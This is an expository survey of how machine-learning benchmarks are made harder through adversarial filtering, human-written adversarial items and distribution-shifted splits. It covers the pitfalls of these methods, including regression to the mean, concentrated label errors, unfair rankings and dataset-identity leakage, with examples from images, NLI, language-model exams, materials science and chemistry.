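The finished set has 7,500 images. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% of them right. DenseNet-121, a network of a different design that was not used to select the images, got 2.16%, whereas ordinary networks usually get at least 90% on standard ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that image networks share weaknesses, such as relying on backgrounds. Networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and snow with shovels. Errors do not always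 transfer between models, however. In one earlier language dataset, BERT's errors had not reliably carried over to a weaker model.

However, the networks also shared their training images, which could explain common failures as well as a common design could. Hendrycks and colleagues tried several ways of raising the score:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2 |
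| ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into one another | 7.3 |
| ResNet-50 with earlier training on ImageNet-21K, about 14 million images | 11.4 |
| Res2Net-152, a larger and modified design | 22.4 |
| DeiT-base, a vision Transformer | 28.2 |

Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A did not clearly help it classify the other 20%, so the images share no simple pattern that a network can learn from a few thousand examples.

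These scores date from 2021 or earlier. Most of the remaining gap closed when networks learned from captioned images on the web. OpenAI reported in 2021 that CLIP scored about 77% without training on ImageNet's labelled images. This suggests that narrow training data caused much of the shared weakness, but CLIP also had a different design and may have trained on photographs from some of the same websites as the test images.

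ImageNet-O, a companion set of 2,000 images, tests whether networks give low confidence to things they have no class for. Hendrycks and colleagues took images from a larger version of ImageNet, excluded the 1,000 standard classes and kept the images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes. A network would score 100% if it were less confident about every one of these images than about any familiar one, and about 17% if its confidence were random. DenseNet-121 scored 16.1% and DeiT-base 24.8%. The test only makes sense for networks whose training classes are known, and it becomes trivial if a network has trained on the larger version of ImageNet. Failure-based selection therefore doesn't always remove the need to know the training data.

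### Writing questions against a model

A filter can only choose among existing items, but people can also write new ones to fool a model, as they did for Adversarial NLI (ANLI). A writer receives a passage, usually from Wikipedia or the news, and a target answer. If the target is "contradiction", the writer adds a sentence that contradicts the passage, and the model classifies how the two are related. If the model is right, the writer tries again. If it is wrong, other people check that the writer's answer is correct. The data was collected in three rounds, and the model was strengthened between rounds, partly by training it on the examples that had fooled the previous model.

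A model can train on such examples and still get many new ones wrong. Le Bras and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on SNLI, then fine-tuned it on each round's own training examples. It scored 58.5% on the first round, 48.3% on the second and 50.1% on the third. Starting from the AFLite version of SNLI instead raised the scores by 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points. Le Bras and colleagues ran this comparison only once, so the two smaller gains may be noise.

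Writers can invent cases that no existing dataset contains, and they can write a new round as soon as models improve. But people have to write and check every item, and the test set depends on which weaknesses the writers happen to find.

### Easy questions that models sometimes miss

Most failure-based tests look for the limit of what a model can do, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looks for lapses on questions that are easy for people. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers first studied blunders that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions, each testing a single skill.

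A question qualified for Google DeepMind's "Humanity's First Exam" only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that it was simple, that people could answer it without special knowledge, and that a failure by a leading model would seem absurd. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

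The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variations, the same models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. When one success in several tries was enough, all five scored 100%, so they could answer the questions, but not reliably.

Giving credit only when a model answers every question in a group correctly lowers any imperfect score. A model that is right 97% of the time on each of four independent questions gets all four right only 89% of the time. The stricter rule is still useful to someone who wants to run a task many times without checking the results. It also widens the gaps between models whose ordinary scores are nearly equal.

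Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Google is continuing the search for failures in public by offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

### Failures that were bad luck

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A question selected because a model failed it once may be hard, or the model may have failed by chance. When the model tries the selected questions again, it usually gets some of them right, so the set turns out easier than it first looked. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

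Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, with a 5% chance of getting each of 900 wrong and a 50% chance of getting each of the other 100 wrong. On one attempt it should miss 45 of the easier questions and 50 of the harder ones. These 95 questions become the test set. If the model answers them again, it should miss about 2 of the 45 and 25 of the 50. Its score rises from 0 to 71% although the model hasn't changed.

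In general, if f is the probability that the model gets a question wrong, its expected error rate on the selected questions is

(average of f²) / (average of f)

with both averages taken over all the original questions. Here that is 0.02725/0.095, or 29%. The selected questions are still three times as hard as the original collection, where the error rate was 9.5%, but far easier than the first attempt suggested.

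The rule for Humanity's First Exam lets in many questions that models usually answer correctly, because five models with four tries each give 20 chances to fail. If every model answers a question correctly 99% of the time, there is an 18% chance of at least one mistake. At 95%, the chance is 64%. High scores on the finished test are therefore unsurprising, even without progress in newer models.

Regression to the mean had little effect on ImageNet-A. A trained image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so chance affects its answers through training. Hendrycks and colleagues' newly trained ResNet-50 could therefore have avoided errors that were due to chance, yet it scored only 2.17%. The strict filter, which used two networks and ten crops, had left very few images that ResNet-50 missed by chance.

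The simplest safeguard is to run the model used for selection again on the finished test and report the new score. Test makers can also keep only the questions that the model gets wrong more than once. In the example with 1,000 questions, the model would get about 27 wrong twice in a row, and it would get 46% of those wrong on a third attempt. But requiring more failures also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because even a good model is marked wrong on them nearly every time. If 5 such questions were added to the 1,000, they would make up about 5% of the test after one failure and 15% after two. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

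## The objection that such tests no longer measure the intended ability

Test makers can always lower scores by keeping the items that models miss, so low scores don't show that a test is good. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that selecting items by model failure is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for making a benchmark useful. They did agree with the builders of adversarial test sets that the standard benchmarks had stopped working, because models had overtaken estimates of human performance on them while experts could still easily find simple questions that the same models got wrong.

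### Four requirements

Bowman and Dahl want benchmarks to show how well a model handles ordinary language in a particular task and subject area. They set four requirements:

- Validity: if one model clearly beats another on the benchmark, it should really be better at the task. The items have to cover the full range of words, constructions and skills that the task involves, and they must not contain clues that let a model score well by other means.
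- Reliable labels: test makers should remove careless mistakes, write clear instructions for annotators and make some provision for items on which sensible people disagree.
- Statistical power: the test should have enough items, and hard enough ones, to detect any difference between models that matters.
- Disincentives for bias: a model without harmful social biases should do better than an otherwise equal model that has them.

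In their view, no benchmark for a difficult and broad language task met all four. They also know of no simple test for the first.

Adversarial filtering helps most with statistical power. Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% or from 98% to 98.1% removes 5% of a model's errors, but detecting the second improvement takes about a hundred times as many items. Bowman and Dahl optimistically estimate that collecting ten labels for each of 500,000 items would cost more than $1 million. A much smaller test is enough if a filter discards the items models already get right.

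Filtering can make a test less valid. It can remove items with trivial clues, but it can also remove the items that test a skill the adversary model already handles well. If the adversary always handles negation correctly, for example, the only sentences with "not" that remain are those that are difficult for some other reason. A new model that gets simple negations wrong would then lose hardly any points for it. Filtering also doesn't correct labels or discourage bias.

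Bowman and Dahl object to "adversarially-constructed, out-of-distribution test sets", but most of their detailed argument is about choosing items that models get wrong. Only part of it applies to splits based on distance. A compact region cut out of a dataset may also cover only a small part of the task, but its items were not chosen because a model got them wrong.

### Different mistakes instead of fewer

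Even if every item is valid and correctly labelled, selecting items by one model's failures can be unfair to that model. Suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If A is the adversary, the test consists of the 100 questions it missed. A scores 0%, while B should score about 90%. A third model that answered only 800 of the original questions correctly should score about 80%, although it made twice as many mistakes as A. Real models share many of their mistakes, which narrows these gaps. If B had also missed 70 of those 100 questions, it would score 30%.

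Bowman and Dahl worry that this rewards researchers for building models that are "different without being better". A team could, for instance, avoid all the data used to pre-train the adversary, so that its own model makes different mistakes. Those mistakes would not lower the model's score, because the test does not include the questions that reveal them.

Checking the items more carefully doesn't solve this problem. Bowman and Dahl suggest occasional competitions that compare several systems by how hard it is to find valid questions that fool each one, with a separate search for each system. They would combine these competitions with regular tests on a conventional benchmark whose training and test items come from the same distribution. Their paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how large the unfairness is in practice.

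### Eighteen models as filter and as subject

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used AFLite, an algorithm that removes items that simple classifiers can answer using a model's embeddings. They adapted it to train its classifiers only on training items and then apply them to separate evaluation items. In each round, it drops every evaluation item that at least 75% of the classifiers get right.

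Phang and colleagues filtered four datasets with adversaries made from 18 models, then tested all 18 models on every filtered dataset. The models ranged from a small relative of BERT with about 45 million parameters to a version of DeBERTa with 1.5 billion. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether one sentence follows from another. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. For each model, the researchers fine-tuned one copy on a small part of the training data to supply embeddings for the filter, and a separate copy on all of it for testing. A model and the adversary made from it therefore shared their pre-training but were different networks.

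Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly all the models. Most models scored between 80 and 90% on the full MNLI validation set. After filtering with DeBERTa v3 large, the strongest model overall, no model scored above 45%. Random guessing would score about 33%. The effect was smaller on the two common-sense datasets, where most models stayed well above chance even after the strictest filtering.

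The weakest models were an exception, doing slightly better on three of the datasets as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on crude rules of thumb, so a filter based on a weak model keeps the items that break those rules. A stronger adversary answers many of these items correctly, so the filter removes them.

Rankings also depended on the adversary. On MNLI and SNLI, strong adversaries scrambled the order of the models. On the common-sense datasets, the better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied. When the filter used a model's own pre-trained base, that model usually fell several places from its rank on the full dataset. No model rose, and the only exceptions to the drop were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall.

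Two datasets that people had written to fool a model gave similar but weaker evidence. On the first round of Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which targeted BERT-Large, about half of the models scored at chance and the stronger ones did clearly better. The second and third rounds targeted RoBERTa-Large. On these, most models scored at chance, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-Large itself scored well below chance. Phang and colleagues had trained their own copy of RoBERTa-Large on MNLI and SNLI alone, so it shared many of the weaknesses that the writers had found in the original.

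AdversarialQA consists of questions answered by passages from a text. Writers produced three sets of questions, each meant to fool a different model. Models scored lower on the sets written against stronger models, but almost all of them still did much better relative to chance than they did on ANLI. Only two of the 18 models tested had served as adversaries for either dataset, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about how much writing examples against a model puts that model at a disadvantage.

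### Disagreement among annotators

Filtering also changed how far people agreed about the answers. Five people had labelled each validation item in MNLI and SNLI, and an item's official label is the one that at least three of them chose. The average share of annotators who agreed with the official label therefore cannot fall below 60%. The table gives this share in percent:

| Items | MNLI | SNLI |
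|---|---|---|
| Full validation set | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| Removed in the first round by DeBERTa v3 Large | 90.6 | 89.6 |
| Left after filtering with BERT-Base | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Left after filtering with RoBERTa-Large | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| Left after filtering with DeBERTa v3 Large | 73.2 | 73.2 |

After the strictest filtering, an average of 3.7 out of five annotators agreed with the official MNLI label, compared with 4.4 on the full set. The number of remaining items did not fall steadily as the adversary got stronger on these two datasets, so a drop in the number of items alone doesn't explain this trend.

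An item with low agreement can be difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and Phang and colleagues do not determine which explanation is most common. Bowman and Dahl illustrate real ambiguity with the question of whether Ed ate a sandwich if he ate a burrito. Most American English speakers would probably say no, but some pedants and regulators say yes. They cite an earlier finding that about 20% of items across several such datasets are significantly ambiguous. A model that learns how annotators usually answer ambiguous questions can match the majority label more often than any individual person, and so appear better than people.

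### How filtering concentrates wrong labels

Wrong labels are especially likely to survive a filter, because a good model's correct answers to mislabelled items count as mistakes.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items, of which 20 have the wrong label. A filter removes 900 easy items, all correctly labelled. The 20 wrong labels are now among 100 items, so the share of wrong labels has risen from 2% to 20%. A model that answers every question correctly would score 98% on the original dataset and 80% on the filtered one.

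These errors can also make a less accurate model score higher than a more accurate one on the filtered test. A model that correctly answers 60 of the 80 correctly labelled items and gives the true answer to all 20 mislabelled ones scores 60%. A model that gets only 50 of the 80 right but repeats 12 of the annotators' mistakes scores 62%.

Humanity's Last Exam shows how large the problem can get. Phan and colleagues rejected questions that language models answered correctly, so a question was more likely to pass this filter if its reference answer was wrong. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions, with repeated model attempts as additional evidence. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689.

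Among these 1,832 questions, many revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score, and the unsettled questions may be sound. But corrections to the wording or the reference answers raised scores considerably. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of five of the models on text-only questions. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or reference answer changed.

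| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

If scores on the other questions stayed the same, GPT-5.2's two gains imply that about a quarter of the questions had a changed wording or answer. On the full test, the errors had lowered these five models' scores without changing their order. On the changed questions alone, however, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

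Some of the gain may come from how the questions were corrected. Experts made the final decisions after seeing the models' answers, which may have made the new reference answers closer to what models tend to say. It is also unclear how many of the errors are due to the selection, since experts writing very difficult questions would make mistakes without any filter. Separating the effect of selection from that of difficulty would require knowing the error rate among the questions that Phan and colleagues rejected.

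### Clues that survive the filter

Models can also solve a filtered test without using the ability it was meant to measure. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most sensible of four endings to a short description. Its makers used BERT-Large to remove wrong endings that were easy to recognise. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) gave models the endings without the description, and about 68% of predictions across the models they tested stayed the same. From their breakdown, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored about 84% with the description and 62% without it, whereas guessing would get 25%.

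They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, look for flaws in all 10,042 validation questions, and compared a sample of its judgments with human judgments. It found several correct endings in 8.0% of the questions and a better ending than the official one in 1.1%. In 85.1%, at least one wrong ending contained something utterly implausible, such as a recommendation of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" seats for a car. BERT-Large had failed to rule out such endings in 2019, but newer models can often recognise them as bad English.

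Chizhov and colleagues attribute the result to flaws in the benchmark, not just to models having been trained on it. Training exposure is hard to rule out, because many of the correct endings come from how-to articles on the public web, and a model may assign a higher probability to a sentence that was in its training data. In either case, much of a high HellaSwag score can come from something other than working out what happens next. The models are more accurate when the description is included, however, so the test still measures some of the intended ability.

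### Replies to the objection

An item with low agreement can still be useful. If 60 out of 100 people say that one sentence follows from another and 40 say that it might, a test can reward a model for predicting that split. Bowman and Dahl recommend considering this approach, as do Phang and colleagues. It requires many more labels for each item, because five annotators give only a rough idea of what people think. Even if 80% of people would choose a label, there is a 20% chance that exactly three of five annotators choose it. Scoring against the spread of answers also doesn't fix plain mistakes, which someone still has to find and remove.

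Test makers can reduce the unfairness to a single model by combining several adversaries. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of adversaries, or giving different weights to the items that different models select. They did not test this, and it would take much more computing time. It also wouldn't fix the low agreement, which appeared to a marked degree with every adversary except the weakest.

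The rankings are unstable partly because of luck. When nearly all the remaining items are too hard, scores bunch together just above the level of random guessing, so small differences decide the order. If a filter left 1,000 items, a model with a true accuracy of 40% would usually score within about 3 points of that. With eighteen models spread over 10 points, adjacent models are on average only 0.6 points apart, so many would change places by luck. But luck cannot explain why models fell when the filter was built with their own base model, because it should have raised some of them as well.

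Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to show how hard a test is, but they do not conclude that people should abandon adversarial tests. They also point out that most of their models were Transformers that read text but do not generate it, so their experiments do not cover models such as GPT-3.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar images

Image researchers face a related problem when they test OOD detectors, programs that should recognise when an image contains nothing a classifier was trained to identify. For a classifier trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, a valid test image must contain none of those classes, even in the background. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets and found that many broke this rule:

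| Test set | Images with an ImageNet object (%) |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| Species | 57.0 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 |

Some of the classes themselves overlapped, such as hayfields in Places and hay in ImageNet. In other cases, the picture happened to include a familiar object, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky. ImageNet-O has a further risk, because its makers kept images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a familiar class. That rule favours images in which the network correctly recognised a familiar object, much as a text filter favours examples with wrong labels. But selection by failure isn't the only cause of overlap, since sets built without it had even more.

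These images penalise good detectors. One shows a flying fox with oranges in the background. The ImageNet classes include oranges but not flying foxes. A vision Transformer confidently recognised the oranges, and the test counted this as a failure to notice an unfamiliar image. A ResNet-50 mistook the picture for a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the test counted this as a success.

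The usual error rate is the share of supposedly unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. If 57% of the images in Species contain ImageNet objects, even a perfect detector would accept about 95% of those and appear to have an error rate of 54%. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent errors on Species were images containing ImageNet objects. Removing such images cut error rates by more than half in some cases. It also widened the gap between a detector based on distances in an embedding and a simpler one based on the classifier's confidence.

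These figures depend on a strict definition. Someone who wants a warning whenever the main subject is unfamiliar might reasonably count the flying fox as a missed case, whatever appears in the background. The test would then need to specify the main subject of each image, which the benchmarks do not do.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked each image themselves. They argue that a test of this kind can be both clean and challenging only if people check it by hand, because an automatic filter would already have to solve the problem the test poses. They chose the classes for variety and difficulty, and do not present NINCO as a representative sample of unfamiliar images. They recommend reporting results for each class as well as the average. ImageNet-O has stayed in use alongside NINCO. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable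 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes both and calls ImageNet-O "a valuable benchmark".

### A training class labelled as unfamiliar

A test can also go wrong because its supposedly unfamiliar class was in the training data. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found such a case while testing a detector on scanned documents. Given a random unfamiliar document and a random familiar one, the detector rated the unfamiliar one as stranger only 32.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar documents were memos, and the model had trained on memos. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the same detector scored 91.1%.

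Balachandran proposes a check that needs no retraining of the main model. A simple classifier given the labels should separate a leaked class almost perfectly, because the model has learned to recognise it. A detector given only the training data should do badly, because the class resembles that data. The check flagged 18 of 20 deliberately leaked settings and one of 32 clean ones. It is less reliable for new classes that are very similar to the training data. The one false alarm came from a model trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and tested on the similar CIFAR-10.

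Balachandran then applied the check to 24 standard pairs of training and test datasets. It flagged only that same difficult pair, and there was no leak. This supports the usual practice of taking unfamiliar images from a separate dataset, at least with respect to this particular mistake. Balachandran does not claim to have surveyed the larger ImageNet benchmarks, or to have found a fault in the original evaluation of the detection method, which had kept its unfamiliar class out of training. Balachandran also withdraws an earlier finding that the gap between the two kinds of classifier grows as unfamiliar data gets closer to the training data. The measure of closeness had been a detection score, which made the correlation circular. With an independent measure, the correlation went from −0.79 to −0.035.

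### Recognising the dataset instead of the novelty

Even with clean images, a detector can pass the test by learning to recognise one OOD dataset rather than OOD images in general. Some detectors use examples of OOD images to set their parameters, and researchers usually test them on other images from the same dataset. This shows that the detector has not memorised individual pictures, but it may still be of little use on unfamiliar images from elsewhere.

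Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, compared this usual check with a stricter one in which the detector never sees the test dataset and uses the other OOD datasets instead. They did this for 11 networks trained on ImageNet and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100. The scores below have the same meaning as Balachandran's, in percent:

| What the detector adjusts | ImageNet, usual check | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, usual check | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
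|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant, chosen on a validation dataset | 89.4 | 89.4 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| Weights on 13 summary features | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Weights on the whole embedding | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On ImageNet, adjusting weights on the whole embedding seemed to add 9.8 points, but only 2.5 of them remained on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, the same method seemed to add 13.7 points but actually lost 6.1, so a detector with no adjustment would have done better.

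The number of parameters mattered less than whether the detector's input showed which familiar classes an image resembled. With the same 13 features as input, Lee and Kang increased the parameters from 13 to about 540,000. The gap between the two checks grew by only 1.6 points, and the score on new datasets hardly changed. They then gave one detector a list of the image's distances to all the classes, and another the same distances sorted by size, which hides the class each one belongs to. When they reduced both inputs to 13 numbers, the gap on ImageNet was 11.5 points for the first detector and 2.3 for the second.

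A formula explains the difference for simple linear detectors:

gap = ‖Δ‖ × (1 − cos θ)

Δ is the shift from the average embedding of familiar images to the average embedding of one OOD dataset, and ‖Δ‖ is its length, scaled by the normal spread of the data. θ is the angle between this shift and the average shift of the other OOD datasets. If all OOD datasets differ from ImageNet in the same direction, θ is zero and a detector trained on some of them works equally well on the rest. For a shift of length 2, a cosine of 0.9 gives a gap of 0.2 and a cosine of 0.4 gives a gap of 1.2. These cosines are close to the averages Lee and Kang measured for detectors without access to the classes (0.91) and detectors with access (0.42). Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured gaps.

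Lee and Kang's ImageNet tests include SSB-hard and Textures, two of the sets in which Bitterwolf and colleagues found many familiar objects. A detector could score well on such images by recognising the dataset, since nothing else marks them as unfamiliar. But Lee and Kang found a gap on every dataset, including the hand-checked NINCO, so mislabelled images don't fully explain it.

Lee and Kang accept some tuning on OOD data. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset, as many researchers do, caused no inflation. They tested only linear detectors and one kind of neural network, on two benchmarks, and the formula applies strictly only to the linear detectors. The gap also shrank as they trained the detector on more OOD datasets, and it was still shrinking when they ran out.

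## Does greater distance make a test harder?

Distance from the training data does not always predict how hard a test is, so increasing the distance may not make a test harder. On CFQ, greater compound divergence is closely linked to lower accuracy. But T5-large did much worse on the SST film reviews than on those from IMDb, although both sets are almost equally far from its training data.

### What the theory guarantees

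Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a model's error on out-of-distribution data. The result covers tasks with two classes. It assumes that the learner picks a rule from some fixed family, such as all the rules that a certain network can represent. For every rule h in the family,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

where S is the training distribution and T is the test distribution.

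- ε_T(h) is the test error, the share of inputs from T that h gets wrong.
- ε_S(h) is the share of inputs from S that h gets wrong.
- ½ d(S, T) is the divergence term. Any two rules in the family disagree on some share of the inputs from S and some share of those from T. The term is the largest gap between these two shares for any pair of rules.
- λ is the lowest total error, on S plus on T, that any single rule in the family achieves.

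The proof compares h with h*, the rule that achieves λ. On test inputs, h's error rate is at most the rate at which h and h* disagree plus h*'s error rate. The disagreement rate on test inputs exceeds the rate on training inputs by at most ½ d(S, T). On training inputs, the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the two rules' error rates. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

The actual error can be far below the bound. Suppose every rule in the family is a cut-off on the number line, with "yes" above it and "no" below. The training inputs are 1, 2 and 3, with the answers no, yes and yes. The test inputs are 10, 11 and 12, and the answer to all of them is yes. A learner that puts the cut-off between 1 and 2 gets everything right, so λ is 0. But cut-offs at 5 and 20 agree on all the training inputs and disagree on all the test inputs, so the divergence term is 1. The bound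 therefore allows a test error of 100%, but the learner's actual error is zero and would still be zero if the test inputs were in the thousands.

Ben-David and colleagues estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. If a rule in the family can do this with 95% accuracy, the divergence term is normally at least 0.9, and the bound is nearly useless. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point about data that a classifier can easily separate. The bound is most informative for test sets close to the training data, so it is less useful to people building distant ones.

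Unlike a large distance, a large λ guarantees a high error. By definition, no rule in the family has errors on the training and test distributions that add up to less than λ. If λ is 0.4 and a model gets 5% of the training distribution wrong, it must get at least 35% of the test distribution wrong. No model from that family can pass the test by learning the training task well. λ can be large because the annotators of the two datasets followed different rules, or because the family is too simple to fit both.

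A small λ does not guarantee success either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a learner without labelled test examples can fail even if the labelling rule stays the same and some rule in the family works well on both distributions. Suppose the example also includes rules with an upper cut-off. "Yes from 2 upwards" and "yes from 2 to 5" both fit the training data perfectly but give opposite answers to every test input, so the learner cannot tell from the training data which is right. Whether a distant test is hard therefore depends on whether the model extends what it has learned in the same way that the task continues.

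### Seven hundred tests on materials

The largest check of whether unfamiliar data is harder comes from materials science. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict a material's formation energy, which is the energy released or absorbed when it forms from its elements. They used three databases of computed materials, the largest with about a million entries. They ran more than 700 tests, each time leaving every material with a certain feature out of training and then testing the models on those materials. The feature could be a particular element, any element from one row or column of the periodic table, or one of three kinds of crystal symmetry.

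The models' scores are R² values, which are 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always giving the average of the test values, and negative for anything worse. In one database, a graph network called ALIGNN, which represents a crystal as a network of atoms and bonds, scored above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, did so for 68%. Tests that left out a type of symmetry were even easier, and ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on all of the most detailed symmetry groups. A slight distortion can move a crystal from one symmetry group to another, so the training data still contained very similar structures.

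The hard cases were mainly hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, with R² below zero for hydrogen and fluorine. Materials with these elements aren't especially hard in themselves, since ALIGNN's R² was 0.996 on a random split of the whole database. Even on the hard tests, the predictions were often useful. ALIGNN consistently overestimated the energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen, so the oxygen test might be considered easy if the goal were only to rank compounds by energy.

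To find out what made some tests harder than others, Li and colleagues looked at where the test materials lay relative to the training materials. They took each model's embeddings, or the input features for XGBoost, and reduced them to two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep similar items close together. They then estimated the density of training materials around each test material and counted it as outside the training region if that density was below a fixed cut-off.

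| Left out of training | Test materials inside the training region (%) | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Elements in the fifth row of the periodic table | 93 | mostly good |
| Materials with five or more elements | 92 | mostly good |
| Magnesium | 76 | mostly good |
| Oxygen | 13 | mostly poor |
| Hydrogen | 13 | mostly poor |

The same pattern held within each test. R² was above 0.9 for the few oxygen compounds inside the training region and close to zero for those outside it. Li and colleagues argue that the test on materials with five or more elements only required interpolation, because nearly all of these materials had close counterparts in the training data. Earlier work had used this test as evidence that large networks acquire a new ability to extrapolate.

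How a model represents elements helps explain why so many tests were easy. ALIGNN and XGBoost represent an element by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so a left-out element can lie between familiar ones. LLM-Prop, a language model that reads descriptions of crystals, treats an element like any other word. It did well on random splits but was the worst model on most of the left-out elements. A test's distance from the training data can therefore depend on the model.

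This is good evidence that a material's position in a model's own representation predicts difficulty better than a label such as "new element" does. But this position is not an independent measure of distance, because the embeddings came from the same networks whose errors it was meant to explain. Density predicted error only on average, and some materials in sparse areas had small errors.

More training data hardly helped on the hard tests, and sometimes made the results worse. When Li and colleagues expanded ALIGNN's training set from 10,000 to a million hydrogen-free materials from the largest database, its average error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold, while its errors on familiar materials kept falling. With a small training set, its errors on hydrogen compounds were centred on zero, but with more data it increasingly overestimated their energies. More data did steadily reduce the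 error on materials with five or more elements, so a developer who tested only on those would wrongly conclude that it improves performance on all unfamiliar materials.

### Splitting molecules by their cores

Chemists who predict the properties of possible drugs have a similar dispute. They often use scaffold splits, which put all molecules with the same core structure, or scaffold, in either the training set or the test set. The argument for these splits was that new drug candidates often have new scaffolds. *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019) found that scores on scaffold splits were, on average, closer than scores on random splits to scores on chronological splits.

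But two different scaffolds can be nearly identical. *Scaffold Splits Overestimate Virtual Screening Performance* (Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester, 2024) gives the example of benzene and pyridine, two rings that differ at a single position. A scaffold split can put molecules built on benzene in the training set and near-copies built on pyridine in the test set. Guo and colleagues instead grouped molecules into seven clusters with UMAP and held out one cluster at a time. Across 60 datasets on the growth of cancer cells, all three of their models did much worse on these splits than on scaffold splits. In one run, the hit rate (the share of molecules predicted to be active that really are) fell from about 80% to zero for the two simpler models. But hit rates also depend on how many active molecules a cluster contains, so distance may not explain the whole drop.

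Reimer, Do and Green (2026), in *Chemical space separation*, question whether scaffold and UMAP splits reliably increase the distance. They measured the average similarity between training and test molecules in eight datasets. In three of them, these splits did not consistently produce less similar training and test sets than random splits did. But averaging over all pairs can hide close matches. If a test molecule has an exact copy among 1,000 training molecules, removing the copy lowers its average similarity by at most about 0.001, although it may make the prediction much harder. The test molecule's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the training set would show the change.

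Guo and colleagues call one split harder than another if models do worse on it. Reimer and colleagues also object to this definition, under which a model that copes well with unfamiliar molecules would make every hard split easy. Measuring distance separately from model performance avoids this circularity and lets researchers test whether more distant splits are harder.

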